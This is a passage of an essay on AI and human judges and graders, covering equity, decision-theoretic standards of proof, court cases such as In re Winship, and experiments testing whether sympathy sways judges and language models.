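Another argument for attending to the stakes is that anyone who decides another person's fate owes that person attention, whether or not it leads to better results. In *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) imagines a woman who goes to a small-claims court to contest a fine. An AI system might process her statement, apply the rules perfectly and send her a correct decision. But a hearing is also supposed to give her someone who listens to her, explains what happened to her arguments and takes responsibility for the decision.

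AI can do some of this. A language model can read everything she submits, including what she says the fine would do to her family, and reply to each point. The American Arbitration Association's system already lets parties correct its summaries of their arguments, which a busy court might not do. It is harder to say whether a model can understand what losing a home is like. Joshua Davis, whose work Avery discusses, thinks that moral judgment needs a conscious, first-person point of view. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a model that perfectly predicted a good judge's decisions would be relying on correlations between things like patterns of syntax. Avery also cites Daniel Dennett's view that human consciousness may be a kind of illusion, which would make the gap between people and machines smaller than it seems.

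Responsibility doesn't depend on settling what consciousness is. In an article also reviewed on Jotwell, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply. Few judges will be evicted, but any of them could be, and a language model can't. The model also won't have to face the tenant or defend the ruling on appeal. A human who adopts its draft can do both if they have read it.

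People seem to care who wrote a ruling. In Avery's experiments, participants judged the same court opinion about the use of a public park, but they gave it less moral authority when they learned that AI had done the research and drafting. The loss was smaller when AI had only helped with the research. These results measure trust rather than the quality of the hearing, and that trust could grow as people get used to AI.

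Human judges may also fall short of the ideal. Cox (2026) points out that they are sometimes unsure what they ought to do, and argues that their ability to explain themselves is therefore a weaker reason to prefer them. Nobody expects a hearing in an exam, and many boards protect candidates by hiding their names from markers. A student can reasonably ask the marker to read the essay closely, but may have to raise concerns about a scholarship with somebody else.

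### Whose hardship gets noticed

Mercy to one party often harms another. In *Boomer* the neighbours proved their case but still had to live with the dust in return for a payment. One judge dissented because he thought the court was licensing a continuing wrong. Counting the stakes can also help the powerful, although most people who favour it are thinking of the weak. The plant's 300 jobs helped its owner, much as HSBC's size helped the bank.

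Judges also can't weigh hardship they don't notice. Suppose two tenants are behind on their rent. One has a lawyer, a doctor's letter and a clear account of what eviction would do to her children. The other is sicker and has nowhere to go, but he speaks little English and is ashamed to talk about his situation. A judge who relies on what the tenants present may let the first keep her home, even though the second would cope worse with eviction.

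The judge's own prejudices add to the problem. In her 1995 book *Life on the Screen*, the sociologist Sherry Turkle described asking students about computer judges. According to The New Republic's *There's No App for Justice*, white students tended to be wary, and one said that judges need compassion for people's particular circumstances. Black students told her that a computer would not see a black face and assume guilt. Modern language models can pick up prejudice from their training data, so the Black students may have been too hopeful about machines. Their doubts about human compassion are still hard to answer, because a judge with discretion to be kind can be kind to some people and not others.

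A defender of equity can reply that these are examples of equity done badly. Aristotle's judge supplies what the lawgiver would have put in the law, and a law applies to everyone, so the correction isn't a favour to the person in court. If the fire alarm justifies marking one student only on the questions she had time to reach, it justifies the same for everybody in the hall, including those who never complained. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, where officials reclaimed large sums from families over small mistakes, such a correction would have reached people who didn't know how to appeal.

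AI could make such corrections easier. A human board that discovers an unfair rule in August can't easily have 10,000 scripts marked again, but it could add the exception to an AI grader's instructions and have all the scripts regraded overnight. Re and Solow-Niederman consider coding equity into the software in roughly this way. It works only for exceptions that somebody has already noticed and can describe, so someone still has to read the complaint about the fire alarm and realise that the rule was unfair. Aristotle thought that some matters would always need a special decree.

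Stating the exception as a rule for everyone also tests whether it was fair. An exam board could publish "Mark only the questions that candidates had time to reach" without embarrassment, but not "The pass mark is 65, or 64 for candidates with a scholarship to lose."

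## The case for letting stakes set the threshold but not the finding

An exam board that worries about students losing scholarships can tell markers to ignore the scholarships, and then consider such losses itself when it sets the pass mark. Under this compromise, a judge or grader reports what it finds regardless of the stakes. The stakes affect only what follows from that finding, through a rule that somebody has fixed in advance for a whole class of cases.

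To set the pass mark this way, the board has to know how strongly a given mark indicates that a student writes well enough. A pass certifies that they do, but one exam can only suggest it. Suppose the board gives a sample of past candidates a more thorough test and finds that 40% of those who scored 64 on the exam were proficient writers. If it knows nothing else about a new student who scores 64, it can estimate a 40% probability that the student is proficient. It then has to decide how high that probability must be for a pass.

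### Working out the threshold

Call the probability p. The board can make two kinds of mistake: a false pass for a student who isn't proficient, and a false fail for one who is. C(false pass) and C(false fail) stand for how much harm each does. If the board passes the student, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of passing is (1 − p) × C(false pass). The expected cost of failing the student is p × C(false fail). Passing is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, and rearranging that condition gives

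p > C(false pass) / [C(false pass) + C(false fail)]

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false fail is three times as bad as a false pass, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The student at 0.4 fails under the first threshold and passes under the second, while the finding stays at 0.4. At three to one, the expected harm is 0.6 from passing this student and 1.2 from failing them, so the board should pass the student even though passing is more likely to be a mistake.

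A grader that reported 0.6 instead of 0.4 out of kindness would also get the student through, but it would mislead anyone who later relied on the number. A college might offer extra writing lessons to anyone below 0.5, and this student would miss them. Out of 100 students like this one, the college would expect 60 proficient writers and get 40. Raising the estimate could also count the same loss twice. If the board has already lowered the threshold to 0.25 because failing does so much harm, a student at 0.2 should still fail, but a grader that adds 0.2 for the same reason will pass that student.

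The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). For a conviction, the numerator of the fraction is the harm of convicting an innocent person. If that is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Günther (2026) notes in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* that the ten-to-one ratio recalls the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

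Kaplan counted only the harm done by mistakes, and critics have objected that correct verdicts may also differ in value. Counting that value can change the threshold a lot. Suppose a wrongful conviction does 10 units of harm, a wrongful acquittal does 1, a correct conviction does 5 units of good, and a correct acquittal counts as zero. A wrongful acquittal then leaves society 6 units worse off than a correct conviction, so the threshold falls from 0.91 to 10/16, or about 0.63. The formula still works if the harm of each mistake is measured as how much worse it is than the correct verdict.

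The formula doesn't supply these costs. Laudan and Saunders (2009) report in *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* that even legal scholars still disagree significantly about how desirable the possible outcomes of a trial are. An exam board would have similar arguments about scholarships. But a board that publishes a threshold of 0.25 has committed itself to a ratio of three to one, and a college that thinks the ratio is wrong can dispute it directly.

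### One threshold for everybody

Kaplan thought that the harm from a wrong verdict would vary with the crime and even the defendant. In an exam, that would mean a threshold of 0.25 for the student with a scholarship and 0.5 for the one without, so identical scripts would get different results again. The teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* raise the worse possibility that a court calculating case by case would convict a man it knew was innocent if convicting him did more good than harm, which is what Rawls feared from telishment.

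A threshold for a whole class of cases avoids this. But a board that chooses 0.25 because many students have a lot to lose will also pass students at 0.4 who have nothing to lose. A pass then becomes weaker evidence of good writing, even for students who would have passed anyway. Colleges can at least find out about the rule change and allow for it, because the board made it openly and for every candidate. They could also ask for students' marks.

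The board has to choose its classes carefully, because "students with scholarships" is a class too. Courts mostly sort cases by the kind of proceeding. A rich defendant and a poor one face the same standard of proof on a charge of theft, even though a conviction may harm one of them much more. A legislature that thought wrongful evictions were worse than wrongful refusals to evict could likewise require stronger evidence in all eviction cases. A judge would still have to find that the poor tenant owed 3,000 dollars if the evidence showed it.

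The MIT notes also point out that a court often can't choose a middle course, such as holding somebody liable in proportion to the probability that they did it. Exam boards can, by offering a resit. Suppose a false pass does 1 unit of harm, a false fail does 3, and a resit does 0.3 through fees and delay but always gives the right result. A resit then has the lowest expected harm for any student whose probability of deserving a pass is between 0.1 and 0.7. The student at 0.4 should take one, and the exact pass mark matters much less.

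### Two standards of proof for one theft

In 1967 a New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning proof that the theft was more likely than not. The boy's lawyer objected that nobody had proved it beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed but replied, "Our statute says a preponderance and a preponderance it is." The boy went to a training school for an initial 18 months, and the state could keep him there until he turned 18.

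The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this result in *In re Winship* (1970), requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt when a child faces confinement for what would be a crime if an adult did it. The justices didn't need to decide whether the judge had misread the evidence. He believed the boy had probably done it, which was enough under the lower standard, but he had conceded that the evidence might not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

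Justice John Harlan, who cited Kaplan's article, explained the difference in a concurring opinion. A court can only form a belief about what probably happened, and a standard of proof sets how confident it must be before acting on that belief. Under a higher standard, courts free more guilty people and convict fewer innocent ones, so the choice of standard should depend on how bad each mistake is. In an ordinary dispute over money, a mistake is about equally bad whichever side it favours, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough.

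New York's highest court had defended the lower standard by arguing that juvenile proceedings were meant to save children, not punish them. The Supreme Court did not accept that good intentions justified finding against a child on weaker evidence. It noted that a judge could still review the child's social history at a later hearing on what to do with him. The boy's circumstances could therefore affect the remedy but not the finding on whether he had taken the money. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented because he thought juvenile courts needed more flexibility, and he hoped the decision would not end a compassionate programme.

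Burger later wrote the opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979), which concerned a man whose mother wanted the state to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was too low a standard, since he stood to lose far more from a mistake than the state did. But it didn't require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because doctors and relatives would have further chances to correct a wrongful commitment, and a seriously ill man left without treatment would suffer too. In the formula, both considerations make the harms from the two mistakes more nearly equal. The Court settled on an intermediate standard, often called "clear and convincing" evidence, which courts also use in some fraud cases.

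It admitted that no direct studies showed whether jurors understood the differences between the three standards. Software has an advantage here because it can compare 0.4 with 0.25 without interpreting a phrase. But courts have been wary of numbers. Kaplan noted that telling jurors to convict at any probability above 0.995 would sound like telling them to accept one wrongful conviction in 200. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, argued that mathematical methods conflict too much with other important values for courts to use them generally. This objection to numerical thresholds is stronger for criminal trials, where a conviction condemns somebody, than for exams, where people already accept a numerical pass mark.

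Günther proposes that the standard of proof in criminal trials rise with the severity of the punishment. In his proof of concept, he counts every three years in prison as one unit of severity, which gives a threshold of 0.91 for a murder punishable by 30 years and about 0.57 for a theft punishable by four years and a fine. He leaves open how severity should be measured. These figures would still be hard to reconcile with *Winship*, where the Court required proof beyond a reasonable doubt in a case about the theft of $112.

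His account also lets the stakes affect the finding. To decide how likely guilt is, a judge needs a starting probability before hearing any evidence, and Günther sets it at one minus the threshold. A more severe punishment raises the threshold, so it lowers the starting probability of guilt. Suppose that in both a murder trial and a theft trial, the evidence is 20 times as likely to turn up if the defendant is guilty as if they are innocent. The judge would end up 67% sure of guilt in the murder trial and 94% sure in the theft trial. Günther wants the lower starting point to protect people accused of grave crimes, but the higher threshold already does that. Anyone who later relied on those probabilities couldn't tell that part of the difference came from the sentences.

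### What higher stakes can buy

The stakes can also determine how much care a case gets before anyone makes a finding. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports. He could respond in writing beforehand and have a full hearing afterwards, but a decision from that hearing could take more than a year. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a full hearing before the payments stopped.

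The Court ruled against Eldridge after weighing three factors: how much the person stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake and how much a better one would help, and what the extra procedure would cost the government. Six years earlier it had given people on welfare the right to a hearing before losing their payments, because they might have nothing else to live on. Disability benefits didn't depend on need, and the Court thought medical reports were easier to judge on paper than the disputes about honesty that often arose in welfare cases. The two sides disagreed about how often the agency got it wrong, with reversal figures ranging from 3.3% of all terminations to 58.6% of one group of appeals.

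If he had been poorer, his argument for an earlier hearing would have been stronger, but that would not have made him more disabled. The Court also refused to design the procedure around rare exceptions, so a recipient without savings would get the same treatment as one with a rich spouse. But it noted that the neediest disabled workers would usually receive a second benefit, which did offer a hearing before payments stopped.

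An exam board could use the same three factors to decide which scripts to read again. AI makes the third factor less important. If a second reading costs a few cents, the board can have every script read twice and avoid the bias of rereading only the fails. But a second reading by the same model may repeat the first one's mistakes, so a person might still need to read the scripts near the threshold.

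### The child and the monkey

This division of labour assumes that a grader can make a finding without any view about how bad a mistake would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't do this. Scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses, and the evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. They must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison takes more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Before the Manhattan Project's physicists set off the first atomic bomb, they had to accept that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and Rudner wondered how high a probability they had demanded.

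Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine, probably free of live virus, that a doctor might want for a child and a vet for a pet monkey. The same evidence could justify giving it to the monkey but not to the child, so a scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would serve either the doctor or the vet badly. If the scientist gave them the probability instead, each could weigh the risk. In the same way, a board that reports a probability of 0.4 lets a college and a shop use different thresholds for the same student.

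Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.4 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.4, and so still makes a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view required a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that it didn't resemble ordinary science, in which physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a probability for each.

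Rudner is right that somebody has to decide when to stop checking. A marker may reasonably read a final exam three times and a practice essay once, so in that sense the stakes affect the grade. But another reading can lower an honest estimate as easily as raise it, whereas a marker who adds 0.2 for the sake of a scholarship knows the direction of the change before reading the exam. Keeping the stakes out of the finding rules out that kind of change, and a marker can do this while admitting that the decision to stop reading involved values.

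### Is a harmful test a bad test?

Testing specialists have a related dispute about validity, which roughly means how well the evidence supports what people conclude from a score. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Foundations of Validity* (1993) that the older account of validity was incomplete because it left out the social consequences of using a test. Others called this part of his account "consequential validity".

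In a 1997 reply subtitled "Right concern, wrong concept", James Popham agreed that people who make and use tests should care about the effects, but he wanted to reserve "validity" for whether the conclusions drawn from scores are accurate. Cambridge Assessment describes a similar, narrower approach, which evaluates a test by its internal characteristics and deals with the uses of its scores separately. The dispute has lasted partly because the field, according to Cizek, has no clear and broadly accepted definition of validity.

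Popham's usage fits better with keeping findings and thresholds apart, but Messick noticed that harm can reveal a flaw in the findings, which a board could easily miss. Suppose an online writing test fails an unusual number of students from schools with few computers, and many of them lose college places. The board investigates and discovers that slow typists ran out of time. The test was partly measuring typing, so the board should fix it or allow more time. If the students really did write badly, their marks would be accurate, and the harm would be a reason to reconsider the threshold or pay for more teaching. Neither account would justify a marker raising one student's score because a scholarship depended on it.

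### When AI graders mix the two

A developer who asks an AI grader for only "pass" or "fail" leaves it to set the threshold. A model whose best estimate is 0.4 needs a cut-off to answer, and if the prompt doesn't supply one, the cut-off will come from the model's training. Suppose the grader fails a script but passes the same script when the prompt mentions a scholarship. The two answers don't show whether the grader raised its estimate or lowered its cut-off. A raised estimate would be a corrupted finding, but the lower cut-off might be roughly what the board would have chosen.

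In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly based on the form in which they must report their results. The same point applies to a grader that has to use a five-point scale. If an essay falls between 3 and 4, the grader must choose whether to risk scoring it too high or too low.

Jurors have the same difficulty, since a single vote expresses both what they believe and how sure they think they need to be. Kaplan approved of jurors often not being told about a defendant's criminal record, but wanted them to know about mandatory minimum sentences. The MIT notes suggest that this is inconsistent. Software reduces the need to choose between withholding information and disclosing it, because a developer can ask the model for a probability, leave the scholarship out of the prompt, and have a separate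 program apply the board's threshold.

That works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 40% of the students the grader puts at 0.4 turn out to be proficient. If only 20% do, a board with a threshold of 0.25 will still pass them all, at an expected loss of 0.8 per student, when failing them would have meant a loss of 0.6. The board can correct a consistent error by testing a sample of students thoroughly and then reading every 0.4 as 0.2. It can't do this if the error depends on what each student wrote about their circumstances, because two scripts reported at 0.4 may then need different corrections.

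Checking calibration also takes many cases. If 91 out of 100 checked findings prove correct, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 85% to 97%, a wide range for a system meant to apply a threshold of 0.91. And many fields have no thorough test to check findings against. Although a board can examine a student's writing again, a court rarely learns for certain who took the money.

Some findings depend on harm because the standard refers to it. Whether a lorry driver took reasonable care depends partly on what an accident would have done, so a driver carrying explosives has to take more care than one carrying bread. But that harm is part of the merits, like the harm from a wrong dose in a medical summary, and a grader can consider it without knowing what the driver will lose if the court rules against him.

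In *Addington* the merits and the stakes were harder to separate. The jury had to decide whether Addington required hospitalisation for his own welfare or the protection of others, and hospitalisation was also what he stood to lose. Nobody disputed that he had threatened his parents and damaged their home, but the Supreme Court observed that the facts were only the beginning of such an inquiry and that the answer depended on how experts interpreted them. An AI system could perhaps estimate how likely he was to injure someone in the next year, and a court could check such estimates against what happened to similar patients. The system would still have to decide whether a risk of, say, 10% justified confining him, which a better estimate of the risk could not settle.

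## Do sympathetic parties sway human and AI judges?

A court can tell a judge to keep sympathy out of a ruling, but it can't easily check whether the judge has done so, because no judge decides the same case again with a more likeable defendant. Researchers can approximate that comparison by writing two versions of a case that differ only in the party, assigning them to judges at random, and comparing the rulings. More than a thousand judges have taken part in such experiments, and researchers have since given language models some of the same cases.

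### The general who showed remorse

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal by a general whom an international tribunal had convicted of aiding and abetting war crimes. The general's army had supported another force that attacked civilians. The appeal turned on whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically towards those attacks. Half of the judges received an earlier decision that required this proof, and the other half received one that rejected that requirement.

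*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes two defendants whom the researchers invented for a real case. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither man's conduct after the war was obviously relevant to what the law of aiding and abetting requires.

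Law professors surveyed about the experiment predicted that the earlier decision would influence the judges more than the defendant would. The earlier decision had no detectable effect, while the rates at which the judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percent. The judges' written reasons covered precedent and policy and never mentioned either man's character, so Vuković could not have learned from his ruling that Horvat would have had a better chance.

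The effect is large, but only 31 judges took part in the experiment. Posner and Saran reanalysed the judges' votes and estimated the gap between the two defendants at 35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 61. Three of the judges voted to reverse while giving reasons that supported the conviction, presumably by mistake, and in a group of 15 or 16 judges, three votes change the result by about 19 points. The judges were also more likely to uphold Horvat's conviction when the precedent favoured him than when it didn't, which is hard to explain except by chance.

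Also, Horvat's remorse may have been relevant. Posner and Saran point out that a judge could treat it as evidence of what Horvat intended during the war, and intent matters to guilt. That might account for part of the gap, although the appeal concerned a point of law.

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn report that 91 students at elite American law schools, given the same case, followed the precedent and paid little attention to the defendant, unlike the judges. Judges in other countries also seem to give precedent little weight. For *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann and colleagues gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, and the effect of precedent was barely detectable.

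### A father, a killer and a forged visa

Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, tested far more judges, using short written cases handed out at judicial training events. In one case, a Peruvian man had pasted a fake American visa into his genuine passport, and 508 judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification document. Some read that he was a father who wanted to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. Others read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down a thief. Of the judges who answered, 44% ruled it forgery in the father's case, compared with 60% in the cartel case.

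The federal trial judges in this group also had to choose a sentence, where they could legitimately show sympathy, and they did. Those who found forgery gave the father 5.2 months on average and the cartel's man 7.9. But sympathy also seems to have affected their rulings on forgery. Of those who gave a sentence, 19 out of 39 ruled that the father's act was forgery, compared with 36 out of 57 for the cartel's man. That gap of about 14 points is close to the 16 points for the judges as a whole. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to confine sympathy to the remedy, at least where the same person decides both.

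Another case concerned a medical marijuana law that accepted a doctor's sworn statement as a defence. The judges had to decide whether a statement obtained after the arrest qualified. When the defendant was a 19-year-old with mild seizures, on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend, 54% of the judges dismissed the charges. When he was a 55-year-old accountant dying of bone cancer, 84% did. In New York the figures were 38% and 81%, but Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two men almost alike, at 74% and 76%. There were only 36 of these specialists, too few to conclude that specialising protects judges from sympathy.

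The researchers also asked 231 Minnesota judges whether a jail could strip-search everyone it admitted. When the person suing was a student arrested at a protest over tuition fees, 84% ruled against the city. When he was a man arrested for attempted murder and armed robbery, only 50% did. Other judges saw a version in which the student or the other man sued on behalf of everyone the jail had searched. Of these judges, 65% ruled against the city when the student sued and 51% did when the other man sued.

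Wistrich and colleagues suspect that the class action reminded judges of all the other prisoners their ruling would cover, most of whom were probably more like the robber than the student. The statistical evidence that the class action narrowed the gap is marginal. Still, courts could easily have judges write down who else a ruling will affect before they make it. A similar experiment with Ohio appellate judges found no sympathy effect. They were slightly kinder to an armed robber than to a nun arrested at an antiwar protest, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

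The gap in the visa case can also be read more optimistically. Wistrich and colleagues say that most judges would have ruled the same way for both men, even though the two were very different.

The law professor Terry Maroney, who studies judges' emotions, agrees that these rulings shouldn't have depended on who the party was. But in *Why Choose?*, her reply to the study, she objects to calling it a study of emotion. The judges gave quick answers on paper about people invented to be instantly likeable or unlikeable. She thinks this tests the "affect heuristic", a mental shortcut in which someone answers an easy question (how do I feel about this?) instead of a harder one (what do I think about it?). Emotions in a real case develop over time and involve real people, and she would rather begin by interviewing judges and watching them work.

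She also thinks some of the cases were flawed. In one, a debtor had run up a credit card bill on either a spring-break trip or visits to her very ill mother, depending on the version, and the judge had to decide whether the debtor had known she couldn't repay it. Wistrich and colleagues admit that what she spent the money on might bear on that.

Maroney's objection is a good reason not to apply the 16 points to a judge who has spent months on a trial. It applies less to exam marking, because a marker also spends only a few minutes reading a piece of paper and relies on a first impression.

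### Sixty-one judges and a car crash

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, found no evidence that sympathy influenced judges. They registered their design in advance, which makes it harder to search for a striking result afterwards, and gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes with realistic documents. The case was also much more ordinary than a war crimes appeal. Posner and Saran later gave the same case to AI models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which includes the details.

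In the case Klerman and Spamann gave to judges, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car driven by her friend Gary Rodgers. A court has valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such awards at $250,000 and Nebraska law doesn't, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies. Some judges were told that the court was in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. The others were told that it was in South Dakota, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends had lived, and they always set the accident in the other state.

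They also varied which of the two friends deserved sympathy, using details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer, but this made no significant difference to the judges' decisions. The judges followed the law only 52% of the time.

The result deserves at least as much weight as the war crimes experiment, since it comes from twice as many judges and a more typical dispute. But 61 judges are too few to rule out an effect. Posner and Saran reproduce the statistical analysis, in which judges were about 21 percentage points more likely to apply the cap when Rodgers, who benefits from it, was the sympathetic party. The 95% confidence interval runs from −9 to 52 points. That range includes zero, but also the 16 points in the visa case and the 35 points in the war crimes appeal, so the human experiments contradict each other less than their headline results suggest.

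The judges may also have been reluctant to apply the cap. The law called for it in 46% of their cases, and they applied it in 31%. Posner and Saran call this "cap aversion" and suggest that judges who had just read a gruesome description of Parker's injuries thought it unjust to deny her full compensation, whether or not they liked her. If so, the judges were reacting to the $500,000 she would lose, which is much closer to weighing the stakes than preferring a paramedic to a drug dealer is. But every judge read about the same injuries and the same cap, so the experiment can't show whether a smaller loss would have moved them less. With so few judges, the apparent aversion could also be chance.

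### Language models hear the same cases

Posner and Saran gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 25 times in each of its four versions. GPT-4o behaved like the law students. It differed most clearly from the judges when the precedent was against the likeable Horvat. GPT-4o upheld his conviction all 25 times, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time.

To make the model more human, they then told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. In its explanations, GPT-4o mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation and then set it aside. It still didn't treat the two defendants differently, but the precedent no longer had a clear effect, so the instruction had made the model less faithful to the law and no more merciful. When the researchers asked it instead to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered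 18 in three versions and 17 in the fourth.

In 2025 Posner and Saran gave the car crash case to OpenAI's GPT-5 200 times. It followed the law, as Klerman and Spamann had defined it, every time, and so did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Six other models followed it between 50% and 92% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on any of the eight. GPT-5 gave the same rulings even when they told it that it was in an experiment and instructed it to consider sympathy.

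However, a perfect score is weak evidence that sympathy has no influence. Suppose GPT-5 gave a 99% probability that Nebraska law applied when Parker was a paramedic, and 90% when she was a drug dealer. It would rule for her both times, so the rulings would not show the difference. Sympathy could more easily change the Minnesota judges' rulings, because the strip-search question was so close that they split almost evenly over the robber. A fairer comparison would use a question on which the model's own answers split, or ask the model for a probability.

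Consistency can also hide a mistake. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the law in every South Dakota run and in no Wyoming run, apparently because it chose the state where both friends had lived whatever the rule was. Its overall score of 50% could be mistaken for guessing. If 61 judges make different mistakes, they will disagree with each other, and an appeal court may notice. A single model that decided every car accident case in Wyoming would get them all wrong in the same way.

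Like the judges, who apparently disliked the cap, GPT-4o and two of Meta's models, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, tended to avoid it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't. Posner and Saran think the models that avoided the cap may have learned from their training data that such caps are unjust. A model can evidently tend towards paying Parker in full even when its decisions don't depend on whether she is a nice person.

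### Told to follow the law, or told to be just

These experiments ask models to act as judges, and a model may reasonably interpret that as an instruction to follow the law. Katz and Zamir (2026) varied the instruction in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The cases were short stories in which the legal rule conflicted with justice.

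The people balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by what was just. Having to give reasons and seeing precedents both affected people but made little difference to the models. Prompts to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made the models somewhat less rigid, though they remained far more rigid than people. Posner and Saran had less success with GPT-4o.

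An exam board could welcome this, since it suggests that a model told to apply the marking scheme will do so. But if a court wants a judge to follow the law and depart from it only in rare cases, no simple instruction seems to produce that behaviour. The wording of the prompt may also matter more than its writer realises. If one arbitration service asks its model for the "correct" award and another asks for a "fair" one, a missed deadline could lose a party the case with the first service but barely matter with the second.

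The models look less detached when no rule supplies the answer. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people because somebody has wronged them. In one story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either gives it back or breaks it. Lucia behaves the same way in both versions, so her character should get the same rating. People in an earlier experiment rated the victim about 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale. DeepSeek V3.1 showed a similar difference, and the other four models showed larger ones, up to 1.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

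Liu ran each prompt only 10 times per model, and a rating of someone's character isn't a verdict. But Liu also had the models set damages, as courts do, in an employment discrimination case. The facts stayed the same while the employer was either an ordinary company or a prestigious one. The models awarded between 1.6 and 3 times as much against the prestigious company, while people awarded 3 times as much in earlier research that Liu used for comparison. The awards also varied widely from run to run, with Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranging from $20 million to $325 million.

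For anyone using AI to mark essays, Liu's results are more worrying than GPT-5's perfect score is reassuring. Deciding whether a title is "captivating" is more like rating Lucia's character than choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law, because no rule settles the answer. Only the marker's own sense of what the work deserves can keep a sympathetic detail from affecting the grade.

### Bias or equity?

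Klerman and Spamann count every departure from the law as an error. Posner and Saran use the same definition to make the results comparable, but they doubt that it is right. The definition is right only if judges should rule without regard to the consequences. Anyone who thinks consequences should count will suspect that some judges who departed from the law were doing their job well.

Some of the judges may not have departed from the law at all. Under South Dakota's standard, courts weigh several contacts, including where the injury happened, and the judges' guidance was only that the parties' shared home state is "likely" to be the right choice. One judge chose Kansas law for two friends from Nebraska because the crash, the car rental and Parker's treatment had all taken place in Kansas. That ruling counts as an error, although it imposed the cap and so wasn't merciful. Averaged across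 the four versions of the case in each state, judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's fixed rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard. Much of their apparent failure to follow the law therefore occurred under the more flexible standard, where GPT-5's perfect record may only mean that it always picked the same one of two defensible answers.

The aversion to the cap is the best candidate for equity, because a judge can state the objection in public and it applies equally to plaintiffs whom nobody likes. According to Posner and Saran, 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps on such damages, including the Kansas Supreme Court, which held in 2019 that the state's cap violated the right to a jury trial. That was after the judges in the experiment had decided Parker's case, in 2017 and 2018. But a Wyoming judge who avoids the cap by pretending that Nebraska law applies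 conceals the real reason, so legislators and other judges can't argue with it as they could with the Kansas court's reasons.

The judges who treated Horvat better than Vuković are much harder to defend. Equity in Aristotle's sense corrects a rule that has failed, and Horvat's work on a reconciliation commission doesn't show that the law of aiding and abetting has failed. A favour to Horvat would also help less sympathetic defendants, because if a court acquits him by holding that prosecutors must prove specific direction, the next Vuković can rely on that holding. Similarly, if a judge rules for the father by deciding that pasting a fake visa into a passport isn't forgery, the ruling also helps the cartel's man, whereas a shorter sentence would have helped only the father.

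Posner's question about having law students as judges suggests that experience teaches people when to bend a rule. *Heart Versus Head* offers some evidence against this. Newly appointed judges were 13 points harder on the cartel's man than on the father, and experienced judges were 16 points harder, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experienced judges were more lenient to both men, so time on the bench may have taught them something, but they didn't learn their preference for the father there. But new judges have usually practised law for years, so they may have learned it as lawyers.

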